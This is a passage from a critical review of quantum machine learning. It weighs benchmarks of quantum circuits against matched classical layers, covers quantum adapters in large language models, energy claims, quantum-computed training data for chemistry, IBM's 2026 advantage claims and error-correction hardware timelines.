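The three researchers, who work at the quantum computing company Xanadu, show how such a record could arise even if quantum models were worse and nobody cheated. In their example, classical models score 0.65 on average and quantum models 0.55, and the quantum designs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum designs and publish only the best one, next to a single classical model, the published averages will be about 0.74 for quantum and 0.65 for classical.

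Shrinking the data to fit a small circuit causes further problems. Many papers use a well-known collection of handwritten digits. When the images are reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training data. Other papers only test whether the model can tell a 0 from a 1, which a simple linear classifier does almost perfectly.

The standard reference is still the benchmark by Bowles and colleagues, who tested 12 influential quantum models on 160 small datasets, simulating circuits of up to 18 qubits. Ordinary classical models, such as support vector machines and small neural networks, did better overall. The team also removed the entangling gates, which link qubits so that they can no longer be described separately. Most of the quantum models did about as well without these gates, and some did better. A classical computer can easily simulate circuits without entanglement,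 however many qubits they have.

### How to tell whether the circuit helps

A fair test replaces the circuit with a classical layer of about the same size. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of stock ranking, trains four versions of one network: one with a trained circuit, one with the same circuit frozen at its random starting angles, one with a classical substitute, and one with nothing in its place. If the frozen circuit does as well as the trained one, training it added nothing. The substitute's starting values also matter, because the obvious choice would have shrunk its output about a thousandfold and made the circuit look good by comparison. *Quantum Deep Learning* adds that the quantum and classical versions should get the same tuning budget, and that experimenters should repeat their runs.

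Whether a classical computer can simulate the circuit also matters, because if it can do so easily, developers can get any gain in accuracy without buying a quantum computer. At 16 bytes per amplitude, a full simulation takes 4 kilobytes of memory for 8 qubits, 4 megabytes for 18, 275 gigabytes for 34 and 18 million gigabytes for 50.

### Later benchmarks

Studies with careful controls have mostly confirmed the 2024 result. *Matched but Not Better* (Siraj B, Habib and Ruban S, 2026) tested simulated 4-qubit models on six clinical datasets, with tasks such as predicting diabetes. The quantum models and five tuned classical ones received the same four input numbers and the same 25 splits of the data. The score was the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it. On average, the quantum kernel scored 0.006 lower than the most similar classical kernel (95%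 confidence interval 0.017 lower to 0.004 higher). The two were therefore practically equivalent, a stronger finding than no significant difference. A quantum kernel without entanglement did equally well.

The same study shows that a negative result can also be a mistake. The quantum kernel did little better than chance when the scaling factor for its inputs was badly chosen. An earlier version of the team's software had this fault, and its "entangling" step produced no entanglement.

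In *The Role of Quantum in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks*, Freinberger and Moser (2026) compared simulated circuits of 4 and 8 qubits with classical layers in networks that classify heartbeats, breast ultrasounds and lung scans. The best circuit designs matched the classical layers on heartbeats and ultrasounds, but most designs did worse.

*Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits* (Fulton, Tsapara and Fulton, 2026) compared 4- and 8-qubit circuits with classical networks built from quaternions, four-part numbers that can describe the same rotations as single-qubit gates. The classical networks outperformed the circuits on three standard image datasets. When a strong pretrained network supplied the inputs, adding entanglement lowered the circuit's accuracy by 9.25 percentage points. However, the models were not equal in size, since the quantum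 ones had fewer parameters and passed on only 6 or 12 numbers per image.

*Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers* (2026) compared a 12-qubit model with a classical network that had almost the same number of parameters. The quantum model reached 79.1% accuracy in noiseless simulation, and the classical network reached 82.2%. Only 15 of the quantum model's 9,565 parameters were in the circuit. In *Quantum Circuits in Diffusion Models* (2026), an 8-qubit circuit inside a generative model did as well as a classical core with 4.5 to 9 times as many parameters, but so did a classical core shrunk to the circuit's size. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (2026) compared seven pairs of models and found no overall quantum lead in accuracy, stability or training time.

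A few studies, however, report that the quantum part helped. In *Quantum-Inspired Hybrid Neural Networks for Neural Decoding* (2026), a study of reading information from brain signals, a circuit that compressed 1,024 numbers into four beat a classical layer of the same shape and size, though mostly with a single random seed. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Peptide-HLA Binding Prediction with Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks* (2026) reports that accuracy fell substantially when classical convolutions replaced the quantum part that extracts features.

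*Parameter-Efficient Quantum NLP for Paraphrase Detection* (2026) describes a quantum model with 2,148 parameters that recognises paraphrases better than classical models of similar size. It also reports that accuracy rises with entanglement, but this trend is based on only four circuits. A correlation as strong as the reported 0.85 would occur by chance in about 15% of samples that small. Beating one classical substitute also does not rule out that another small classical layer would have done better.

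### Rotations inside Llama

Language models handle thousands of numbers for each token, far more than a small quantum circuit can take in. In 2026, researchers from the company Multiverse Computing and several universities got around this by dividing the numbers among many tiny circuits.

*Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) added such an adapter to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The layer receives 4,096 numbers per token. The adapter splits them into 1,024 groups of four and rotates each group by multiplying it by a 4-by-4 matrix that preserves its length. A formula called the Cayley transform builds each matrix from six adjustable parameters, so the adapter has 6,144 parameters in total.

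Four numbers fit into the amplitudes of two qubits, and the rotation then becomes a two-qubit gate. The team trained the rotations on classical computers and left the rest of the model unchanged. To run the adapter on a 156-qubit IBM processor, they prepared each group of four numbers as a two-qubit state, applied the gate and measured the qubits, repeating this 8,192 times. The square roots of the measured frequencies give the sizes of the new numbers but not their signs, so the adapter reuses the signs of the inputs.

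The usual score for language models is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model chooses between. The adapter lowered it from 8.877 to 8.752. An unrestricted classical matrix in the same place lowered it to 8.585, but with about 2,700 times as many parameters. The original Llama had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the rotations. The paper also presents two exam questions that only the adapted model answered correctly, but on the whole exam it scored 69.5% and the original scored 69.3%.

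The perplexity figures come from classical computation. Rotating all the groups takes about 16,000 multiplications per token, which a laptop can do in microseconds. The IBM processor took three minutes for one token and almost four and a half hours for a full question and answer. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits are easy to simulate and call the hardware run a demonstration of feasibility.

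The team expects larger circuits to save memory. A 10-qubit circuit with about 2,000 gate settings could perform a rotation that would otherwise take 524,000 parameters. But a classical computer can store the same 2,000 settings and simulate the circuit, so at that size the saving doesn't require a quantum computer. Noise is a more immediate obstacle. When the team simulated the IBM processor's errors in a smaller language model, going from two-qubit to three-qubit blocks raised perplexity 35-fold.

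### Replacing blocks of a larger model

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block lets the tokens exchange information, then transforms every token separately. In November, *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026) replaced up to 16 consecutive blocks of the 48 in the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B with one quantum module. The module divides the 2,048 numbers that represent a token among 32 circuits of 8 qubits, where each number sets the angle of a gate. A trained classical layer, which contains 90% of the module's 145,281 parameters, then combines 64 measured averages from each circuit.

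Replacing eight blocks removed 16% of the model's parameters and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 8.67 to 8.75. But those blocks came from the middle of the stack, where deleting any single block makes little difference. When the team removed the circuits and the layer that reads them, leaving only simple classical mixing steps, perplexity was within 1% to 3% of the full module's.

The team therefore also replaced a single block near the start of the stack, where a deletion does much more damage:

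| In place of the block | Perplexity | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original block | 8.67 | – |
| Nothing | 11.94 | – |
| Classical mixing steps only | 12.79 | 3 |
| Full quantum module | 9.31 | 3 |
| Quantum module without entanglement | 9.00 | 2 |
| Quantum module with circuits frozen at random angles | 9.08 | 1 |
| Classical network of the same size | 9.01 | 3 |

The circuits and their classical layer clearly help, since adding the mixing steps alone gives worse results than adding nothing. But the circuits need neither training nor entanglement. A fixed circuit turns its inputs into a varied set of numbers, and the classical layer can learn which combinations are useful. With so few runs, the small differences between the last four rows are uncertain. Amoussou and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and claim no quantum advantage.

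The team did all the training in simulation. They then ran the eight-block version's trained circuits on an IBM processor, 14 at a time, while the model answered two prompts. Its highest-ranked next token matched the original model's at 28 of 30 positions, as it did in noiseless simulation. Each token required three jobs of about a minute and a half.

### Vision models

In October, *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (Syfullah and Khalil, 2026) tested simulated circuits of 4 and 8 qubits in a version of LLaVA-OneVision with about 900 million parameters. The model had to judge whether statements about the positions of objects in a picture were true. The best hybrid model, with an 8-qubit circuit between the image-processing part and the language model, got 80.7% right. The classical model got 78.4% after full retraining and 79.0% with LoRA,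 which trains only a small number of added parameters.

This was the best of 16 hybrids in which the team added a circuit and retrained the whole model. The 16 averaged 78.8%, hardly more than the classical model. With 1,097 test statements, chance alone shifts a score by about 1.2 points. Picking the best of many designs produces the bias that Bowles and colleagues described. Syfullah and Khalil also used the same statements both to choose when to stop training and to calculate the reported scores. They acknowledge these limits and say that confirming a gain would take more random seeds, separate test data and a comparison with classical layers of equal size.

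They also tried replacing existing layers with quantum circuits. Replacing a large layer in the last block with a 4-qubit circuit kept accuracy at 79.2% with 13 million fewer parameters, but they did not check whether a tiny classical layer would have done as well. Replacing layers near the start of the language model reduced accuracy almost to the level of random guessing. The circuits did not reliably protect against manipulated images, and the strongest attacks fooled every model on all 40 images tested.

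Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Scaling Laws of Quantum Vision Transformers*, simulated image classifiers in which circuits of 5 to 25 qubits compute part of the attention step, and trained them on up to 30,000 images. The error fell towards a minimum as they added qubits, layers or images. The contribution of each to the error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number used. Classical networks follow similar scaling laws.

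But these circuits use only states in which exactly one qubit is 1. A 25-qubit circuit therefore uses only 25 amplitudes instead of 33 million, and a 25-by-25 matrix describes the whole circuit. Adding a qubit amounts to widening a classical network by one number. The team found that extra qubits can sometimes make up for fewer classical parameters, which in this design means trading depth for width. They left the comparison with classical transformers to future work.

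### The claim about tens of noisy qubits

Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, but it is about quantum data. The data are quantum states constructed for a task that the team itself calls contrived. All the amplitudes of a state have the same size, and a hidden rule determines which are negative. The learner has to name two addresses that differ by a certain pattern of bits and say whether their amplitudes have the same sign. The pattern is the same for every state, so the learner can work it out from training examples.

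A quantum computer that has learned the pattern can make the two amplitudes interfere, much as in the two-bit list example. Without noise, it needs only one copy of the state. A learner that must measure all states in a fixed way before it knows the pattern needs exponentially many copies. Danaci and colleagues estimate that, with 30 to 40 noisy qubits and a million measurements a second, such a learner would need months or years to match the quantum computer's accuracy.

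The result was extrapolated from simulations of circuits of up to 22 qubits with realistic error rates, not measured on a quantum device. It would not carry over to text or images, because a classical computer can reread that data any number of times, while measuring a quantum state destroys it.

### Energy

Companies also promote quantum computing as a way to reduce AI's electricity use. Digital Journal's *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder* (2026), for example, describes a field test in which the Australian startup Diraq is putting a small silicon-based quantum computer into a commercial data centre in Sydney. Such a test can show that the machine works outside a laboratory, but it would show an energy saving only if the machine did part of AI's work with less energy than a classical chip.

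In *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models*, Knitter, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a 36-qubit trapped-ion machine from IonQ, where most of them work. In their system, a classical language model turns a film review into a list of numbers, a classical layer reduces the list to one number per qubit, and a quantum circuit classifies the review as positive or negative.

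The researchers logged the machine's power draw every second while it ran circuits of 10 to 28 qubits, 600 times per input. For this test they used random gate settings and discarded the answers. The energy used grew roughly in proportion to the number of qubits. They also used software to estimate the energy an Nvidia L4 graphics processor needs to simulate the same circuits. That estimate grew exponentially with the number of qubits. Extending both curves gives a break-even point at about 34 qubits, which is larger than any circuit they measured.

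This comparison is relevant only to someone who needs that particular circuit. A developer could instead classify reviews with logistic regression, which adds up the numbers in the list with suitable weights. In a separate test on 250 reviews, the 18-qubit circuit classified 90.8% correctly, compared with 89.1% for logistic regression and 89.6% for a support vector classifier. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance. A filter raised the circuit's score to 91.2%, but the team had chosen the filter's settings using the same reviews.

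That accuracy took 20,000 runs per review instead of 600. The team says the machine draws roughly 5 kilowatts and a two-qubit gate takes roughly 0.9 milliseconds. At those rates, the two-qubit gates alone would take 19 minutes and use 1.6 kilowatt-hours per review, while logistic regression uses a tiny fraction of a joule once the list exists.

Knitter and colleagues call full simulation a kind of worst case for classical computers. Circuits as shallow as theirs can be simulated with a method that needs much less computation, growing only polynomially with the number of qubits. They expect the quantum machine to use less energy than this method too, at sizes that noisy machines can reach, but have not tested this. They trained the circuits in simulation and did not measure how much energy training would take on the quantum machine.

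Even a confirmed saving on such a circuit would hardly affect AI's total consumption, because the language model that processes the review still runs on classical chips. A large saving would require quantum computers to take over the matrix multiplication in these models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that quantum computers would outperform classical ones at this task only at sizes far beyond that of any existing model.

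### From small circuits to large ones

Small experiments can show whether a circuit runs on real hardware, how much noise harms it, and whether it beats a classical layer of that size. They are also good at exposing false explanations, such as that entanglement caused a gain. But an advantage that depends on a circuit being too hard to simulate cannot appear in circuits that are easy to simulate, so failures at 4 or 18 qubits are only weak evidence about machines with hundreds of logical qubits.

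Successes are also hard to extrapolate. In noiseless simulations of the IonQ circuits, accuracy rose from 90.0% with 10 qubits to 92.1% with 18, but each extra qubit also gave the circuit one more number describing the review, so the added input may explain the gain. It would be better evidence if the circuits' lead over classical layers of the same size kept growing as both got bigger, but none of the controlled comparisons above shows this.

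Training is another obstacle, because full simulation is no longer practical beyond about 50 qubits. Each circuit in the Qwen module has 60 trainable gate angles, and measuring the effect of each angle takes two evaluations. Even with all 32 circuits handled in parallel, a single token would take 120 evaluations, or about nine hours at the speed of the IBM runs. The team trained each module for 20,000 steps, with many tokens per step. *Scalable On-Hardware Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) describes ways to speed up training by measuring several angles in parallel and training one layer at a time, using circuits of up to 32 qubits that fill gaps in clinical records. Larger circuits may still run into barren plateaus, where the effect of each angle is too small to measure in a reasonable number of runs.

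## Quantum computers as a source of scientific data for AI

A quantum computer can also help AI indirectly, by calculating properties of molecules or materials for an ordinary neural network to learn from. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, suspect that this will be the first contribution to AI with a real-world impact from quantum computing. It doesn't require training a large quantum circuit or loading a huge dataset into the quantum computer, but the benefits may be limited to a few sciences.

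### Why molecules suit quantum hardware

The electrons in a molecule form a quantum system, with one amplitude for each way of arranging them. If there are 100 places that can each be empty or hold an electron, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, amplitudes. No classical computer can store that many, but 100 qubits can hold them, and short sequences of gates can simulate how the electrons interact. The input is small, just the types and positions of the atoms, and the user often wants only one number, such as the energy. Loading and readout are therefore much less of a problem than with text or images.

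Quantum computers can provably simulate how such a system changes over time without an exponential number of steps. It is less certain that they can find its lowest energy efficiently. Phase estimation, the subroutine that HHL uses to find eigenvalues, can measure this energy, but it works well only if the computer starts in a state that resembles the lowest-energy state.

Chemists now rely on classical approximations. Density functional theory, the usual choice for larger molecules, takes time that grows as N³ to N⁴, where N is the size of the system, so doubling the size takes 8 to 16 times as long. More accurate methods scale as N⁶ or worse, so doubling the size takes at least 64 times as long. The faster approximations are least reliable when electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that each electron's behaviour depends heavily on the others, as in some catalysts and superconductors.

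### Training a model of molecular energies

Suppose chemists want to know how fast a catalyst breaks a chemical bond. They need the molecule's energy for many different positions of its atoms, because the slope of the energy gives the force on each atom. Following the atoms for a billionth of a second, in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second, takes a million energy calculations. If a quantum computer needed an hour for each, the simulation would take 114 years. A neural network could shorten this considerably:

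1. The quantum computer calculates the energies of 1,000 well-chosen arrangements of the atoms, which takes 42 days.
2. The network learns to predict the energy from the positions.
3. The chemists run their simulation with the network's predictions. At a millisecond each, a million predictions take 17 minutes.
4. Where the network is unsure, the quantum computer calculates a few more energies and the training continues.

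A thousand examples may be enough because the energy usually changes smoothly as atoms move. Developers can also build known facts into the network, for example that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Many networks calculate the energy by adding up a contribution from each atom based on its immediate surroundings, so what they learn about one molecule carries over to others with similar parts.

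The examples need to be accurate because small errors in energy can cause large errors in predicted reaction speed. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five, and an error of five changes it by a factor of about 4,600. A network trained on approximate energies learns their errors, and more examples of the same kind won't remove them. A small set of very accurate energies could therefore be more useful than a large set of rough ones.

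Some theory supports this hope. Researchers have proved that a classical model trained on suitable data can easily predict certain properties of quantum systems that are hard to calculate classically. Dunjko (2022), in *Quantum learning unravels quantum system*, points out that training data can thereby close the gap between classical and quantum computers. If laboratory measurements can supply the data, a quantum computer is unnecessary. Other problems, such as discrete logarithms, probably stay hard for classical models even with data.

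### The 2022 experiment on learning from quantum states

A quantum computer could also receive quantum states directly from a sensor or an experiment and process them before measuring them. In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021, published in *Science* in 2022), Huang, Broughton and colleagues tested the processing step on Google's Sycamore chip.

An experimenter can measure a qubit along one of three directions, X, Y or Z, and gets +1 or −1. Measuring along one direction destroys the information about the other two. In the main task, the learner receives copies of an unknown state of n qubits with a hidden pattern of directions, such as X for the first qubit, Z for the second and so on. Measuring the qubits along these directions and multiplying the outcomes gives the same sign 97.5% of the time. Any other pattern gives each sign half the time. After the learner has finished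 measuring, it sees two patterns and has to identify the hidden one.

A conventional learner measures each copy separately, before it knows which patterns it will need to compare. If it picks a random measurement direction for each of 20 qubits and the pattern involves all of them, it chooses the right combination about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Cleverer measurements do better, but the team proved that every conventional strategy needs on the order of 2ⁿ copies for n qubits.

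A learner with quantum memory can store one copy until the next arrives, then measure the two together. For each pair of corresponding qubits, this joint measurement shows whether they agree along X, Y and Z at once, without revealing the outcome for either qubit. The learner can later use these records to check any pattern by multiplying the agreements (+1) and disagreements (−1). The product is +1 about 95% of the time for the hidden pattern and 50% of the time for a wrong one. Without noise, about ten pairs of copies are usually enough, however large n is.

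The largest test used 20-qubit states, and therefore 40 qubits in total. The team fed the noisy results to a classical neural network trained on simulations of fewer than eight qubits. *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments* (McClean and Huang, 2022) reports that the network reached 70% accuracy with 10,000 times fewer measurements than a conventional learner would need. The conventional figure is theoretical, because the team's conventional runs never reached 70% with 10 or more qubits, even with 5,000 measurements. In a second test, a classical algorithm used data from joint measurements to sort unknown processes by whether they looked the same when run backwards in time, but it failed on conventional data.

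Huang and colleagues also proved exponential savings for finding the main component of a noisy quantum state and for learning to predict what a physical process does. Faster classical computers cannot remove these advantages, because a conventional learner is limited by data, not computing power. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) extends the proof to noisy devices whose errors nobody has measured in advance.

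But the researchers prepared the "unknown" states on the same chip that analysed them, and McClean and Huang themselves call the test "contrived". A real application needs a transducer, which moves a quantum state from a sensor into the computer without destroying it. Dunjko expects this to be difficult at the Large Hadron Collider but more feasible for small experiments, such as those using defects in diamond. Simpler sensors may be enough for some uses. *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit* (2026) gives a method for calculating the largest advantage that given quantum resources could add to a sensor, and for designing the measurements that achieve it.

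### Google researchers' case for combining the two fields

In their July 2026 review, Tomašev and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle". Neural networks already help decode error syndromes and could help find better error-correcting codes. Better quantum computers would then produce data for better models of materials, and those models might explain the tiny defects that disturb superconducting qubits. Tomašev and colleagues want the field to stop trying to load massive classical datasets into quantum memory and to concentrate on naturally quantum problems. They also note that the field has no large standard dataset of quantum states comparable to ImageNet, the image collection that helped drive progress in computer vision.

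*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), an essay in *Daedalus*, gives examples of data that would be very hard to get in other ways. One is the way a plasma slows down fast particles just before a fusion reaction ignites. Experiments can maintain these conditions for a billionth of a second at most, and the essay puts the cost of one second of data at hundreds of trillions of dollars. Another is the shape of proteins attached to a membrane or to another molecule, which magnetic resonance often fails to determine. A quantum computer might work out distances between atoms from signals too complex for classical analysis. So far, Google's team and its collaborators have shown this only for small organic molecules.

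Neven founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, and Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, co-founded a quantum networking company. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by its centenary in the 2050s. They argue that physics determines which operations a computer can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. That doesn't follow for every task, because a possible operation can still cost too much. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to keep a mostly classical system for economic reasons, since there will probably always be tasks that quantum computers do no better than classical ones.

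Spiropulu and Neven also hope that quantum computers will reduce the computation needed for training. They cite a quantum method that takes about n + t·log n steps for n training examples and t passes through the data. Ordinary training takes about t·n² steps if the network grows with the dataset. The quantum method requires QRAM, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a fault-tolerant version at a reasonable cost. They write "We don't know yet" about whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning matter in practice.

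### IBM's claims and the classical replies

In July 2026 IBM announced that quantum computers could already do things that classical computers could not. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents three results, only two of which simulate physics. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reported the three results as advantages in useful computations.

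The third, a joint project with the University of Chicago, produces random strings of bits. Its circuits consist mostly of gates from the easily simulated Clifford family, such as Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates. The researchers added T gates, which are outside that family, to make the circuits harder to simulate. Extra qubits detected errors, and the researchers discarded the affected runs. The first version had 70 data qubits and 468 T gates and produced 2,051 valid samples in 16.1 minutes. The team certified a fidelity of at least 0.284, where 1 means the final state is exactly right.

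In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 samples in 37.3 minutes on 256 graphics processors. The qubits formed an open line, so they could work through the circuit from one end of the line to the other rather than in time order. This took a table of 2³⁵ numbers instead of 2⁷⁰, regardless of the number of T gates. They estimate that producing samples of the same quality as IBM's would take 10.6 minutes.

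IBM's team responded with a version that used 64 qubits in a ring and 314 T gates, reported in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026). In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, matched it on eight graphics processors. They produced 1,389 samples in 864 seconds, compared with 870 on the quantum processor, and certified a fidelity of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349. The circuit was easier to simulate than it looked because T gates could go only where they would not affect the error checks. As a result, 278 of the 314 were in the last ten of 73 layers, where they add little to the classical computation. IBM's team has since posted a version with 35 T gates in the first half of the circuit. It is beyond the methods of Qiu and colleagues, but its certified fidelity is only 0.162.

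The two physics results are closer to the kind of data an AI model could use. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026), from Qedma and its partners, uses up to 74 qubits to simulate a model of a magnet under repeated pulses. The quantum computer showed lasting oscillations that two leading classical simulations missed. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) reports that those simulations ran on 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer and that their results began to diverge after about seven pulses at 51 qubits. Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines reproduced the signal at selected points.

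In the other physics experiment, the company Algorithmiq used 56 qubits to estimate how information spreads through a disordered material. The estimates agreed to within 0.03 under five different noise conditions, but the method gives no limit on how far they could all be from the true value. A network trained on these estimates would learn any error they share as if it were physics. IBM (2026) said in July that the result was still competitive with the best classical methods after eight months on a public website where researchers post challenges.

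Begušić, Gray and Chan (2023) soon reproduced an earlier IBM simulation of a magnet, which used 127 qubits, with approximate classical methods that ran orders of magnitude faster than the quantum experiment and could reach higher accuracy. PostQuantum concludes that none of the three 2026 results shows a commercially useful speed-up over the best classical alternative.

### Effects on AI's abilities, costs and pace

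Data from quantum computers will be valuable only for problems where classical methods and laboratory measurements are inadequate, and AI is reducing the number of those problems. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from measurements that laboratories had collected over fifty years. Other neural networks improve density functional theory or represent quantum states directly. Spiropulu and Neven accept that classical methods can sometimes approximate a molecule's lowest-energy state well, but see a stronger need for quantum computers in simulating how systems change over time.

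Where AI models do need quantum data, the gain in capability could be large but narrow. A model with better molecular data might find catalysts or drugs that present models miss, but there is no obvious reason it would also write better software or reason better about law. Tomašev and colleagues expect quantum data to spread to other areas of AI eventually, and suggest that AI agents might use quantum computers as tools. Such an agent could answer harder questions in chemistry, but its general reasoning would stay the same. Better materials might one day lead to better AI chips, though someone would first have to make and test the materials.

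This route also doesn't make training cheaper. At the $1.60 a second that IBM charges for a small processor, the 1,000 energies in the catalyst example would cost about $5.8 million, and a machine able to calculate them might cost more per second. The data could still be worth the cost, since many models can reuse it and the alternative may be years of laboratory work. The network would train on classical chips, so its training would still be measured in FLOPs, but that count would leave out the quantum computer's work, which would reach the network only as a dataset.

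The timing depends mainly on error correction. Tomašev and colleagues think reliable data on a wide range of quantum systems will probably require early fault-tolerant machines, which they say may be only a few years away.

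## When useful quantum machines might arrive

Tomašev and colleagues may be right that early fault-tolerant machines are only a few years away, but those machines could not break encryption or train neural networks. Forecasts often give a single date for all three milestones, even though they require machines of very different sizes. A machine that could speed up AI training may never exist.

### Three different dates

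Troyer and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer needs at least about 100 logical qubits, with one error in 10¹⁰ operations, to be useful. Codebreaking takes more, and the usual benchmark is RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme that is safe only as long as nobody can factor 2,048-bit numbers. Craig Gidney of Google published the least demanding method in 2025. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method uses 1,399 logical qubits and 7 × 10⁸ Toffoli gates.

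A machine of that size could also supply data for neural networks. Proctor and colleagues give the example of FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that lets some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Calculating one of its energy levels takes 1,459 logical qubits and about 10⁹ Toffoli gates. AI could therefore start to benefit from hard chemical calculations around the time quantum computers can break RSA-2048, or somewhat earlier for easier molecules.

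Speeding up the training of the networks themselves is much harder. At the 200 gates per multiplication that Hoefler and colleagues assume, one run of the factoring circuit could do at most 3.5 million multiplications. An H100 graphics processor does that many in a few billionths of a second. Factoring is still worthwhile because its input is only 256 bytes and no known classical method could complete it. Training involves huge amounts of data, and classical chips are already good at it. Classical training also gets cheaper every year, while a 2,048-bit number will be as hard to factor in 2040 as it is today. Without a much better algorithm, and probably a large QRAM as well, quantum computers may never speed up training.

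### Hardware in late 2026

The number of qubits is a poor guide to what a quantum machine can do, because machines differ so much in error rates, connections between qubits and speed. Proctor and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, Quantinuum and other institutions measured the largest random circuit each machine could run while keeping at least about 61% of the ideal signal. They counted only circuits whose number of gates lay between the square and the cube of the number of qubits, because narrower or shallower circuits are easy to simulate on classical computers.

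| Machine | Type | Physical qubits | Largest circuit (gates) | Gates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | Superconducting | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | Superconducting | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | Trapped ions | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios, using logical qubits | Trapped ions | 98 | 40 | 4.9 |

On the same scale, factoring RSA-2048 takes about 2.5 × 10⁸ gates and simulating FeMoco takes about 3.4 × 10⁸. The factoring circuit is about 170,000 times larger than the best result in the table.

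Helios did worse with logical qubits than without them. The researchers chose a simple seven-qubit code that can correct only one fault at a time, and its checks added many operations that could themselves fail. Over three successive versions of the experiment on the same hardware, they raised the score from 24 gates to 40 and the speed from 1.3 to 4.9 gates a second.

Better codes do protect information, at least while it is stored. Google reported in 2024 that a logical qubit made of 101 superconducting qubits failed about once in 700 rounds of error checking, and that each widening of the grid by two qubits roughly halved the error. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reported a far lower rate, about five failures per million rounds, for a logical qubit made of 73 ions in Helios. Each comparable increase in code size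 cut the error about twelvefold. The estimated failure rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from three to nine per million.

If both trends continued in larger codes, reaching an error rate of one in 10¹⁰ per round would take about 430 ions per logical qubit, compared with about 5,200 superconducting qubits of the quality Google had in 2024. But a round takes a few milliseconds with ions and about a microsecond on Google's chip. If the Toffoli gates ran one after another and each took 10 milliseconds, a single run of the factoring circuit would take 81 days. Factoring RSA-2048 takes several runs (about ten, judging by Proctor and colleagues' figures), so one machine would need more than two years. A codebreaker could shorten the wait by dividing the runs among several machines. For machine learning, where slow gates are already a main obstacle,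 ions look worse than superconducting qubits.

A useful machine must also compute with the qubits it stores. Lavasani and colleagues used a smaller code on Helios and measured about seven errors per 100,000 logical two-qubit operations. These were Clifford operations, which are not enough for a general computation. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes another Quantinuum code, which holds two logical qubits in only 20 data qubits and has an error rate of about five in 100,000 per round. Simulations suggest that better physical gates could lower this rate to between one in a million and one in a hundred million.

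Quantinuum and JPMorganChase have also run the linear-systems algorithm HHL on error-corrected logical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). Their largest experiment used 12 logical qubits but ran a different algorithm. The researchers used fault-tolerant components but did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

News reports give larger numbers of logical qubits for superconducting machines. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes IBM's sampling experiment with the University of Chicago as a run on 70 "error corrected" logical qubits. Over 2,415 two-qubit operations, the logical qubits' effective error rates were about a tenth of the physical qubits' rates. But the experimenters discarded faulty runs instead of correcting the errors, and discarding runs is impractical in a long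 computation.

The same caution applies to neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place and move. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, reports that the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms. Its code detects errors but can't identify which qubit to fix. In 2025, however, a Harvard-led team showed error correction below the threshold on up to 448 atoms. Atoms are easier to add than superconducting qubits, and Caltech physicists have held more than 6,000 in one array. But gates and measurements on atoms are slow.

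Photonic machines, which use particles of light called photons, are the hardest to compare with the rest. Their main problem is losing photons. In 2025 Xanadu connected 35 chips into a 12-qubit system, and PsiQuantum reported an accuracy of about 99.2% for its basic two-qubit operation. Neither result included a logical qubit that outperformed the physical qubits it was built from.

### What the makers promise

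The makers have announced these targets themselves:

| Maker | Type | Target | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Superconducting | 200 logical qubits and 10⁸ gates in 2029; 2,000 logical qubits and 10⁹ gates in 2033 | 2025 |
| Google | Superconducting | A useful error-corrected computer by 2029 | 2021 |
| Quantinuum | Trapped ions | Hundreds of logical qubits in 2029 | 2024 |
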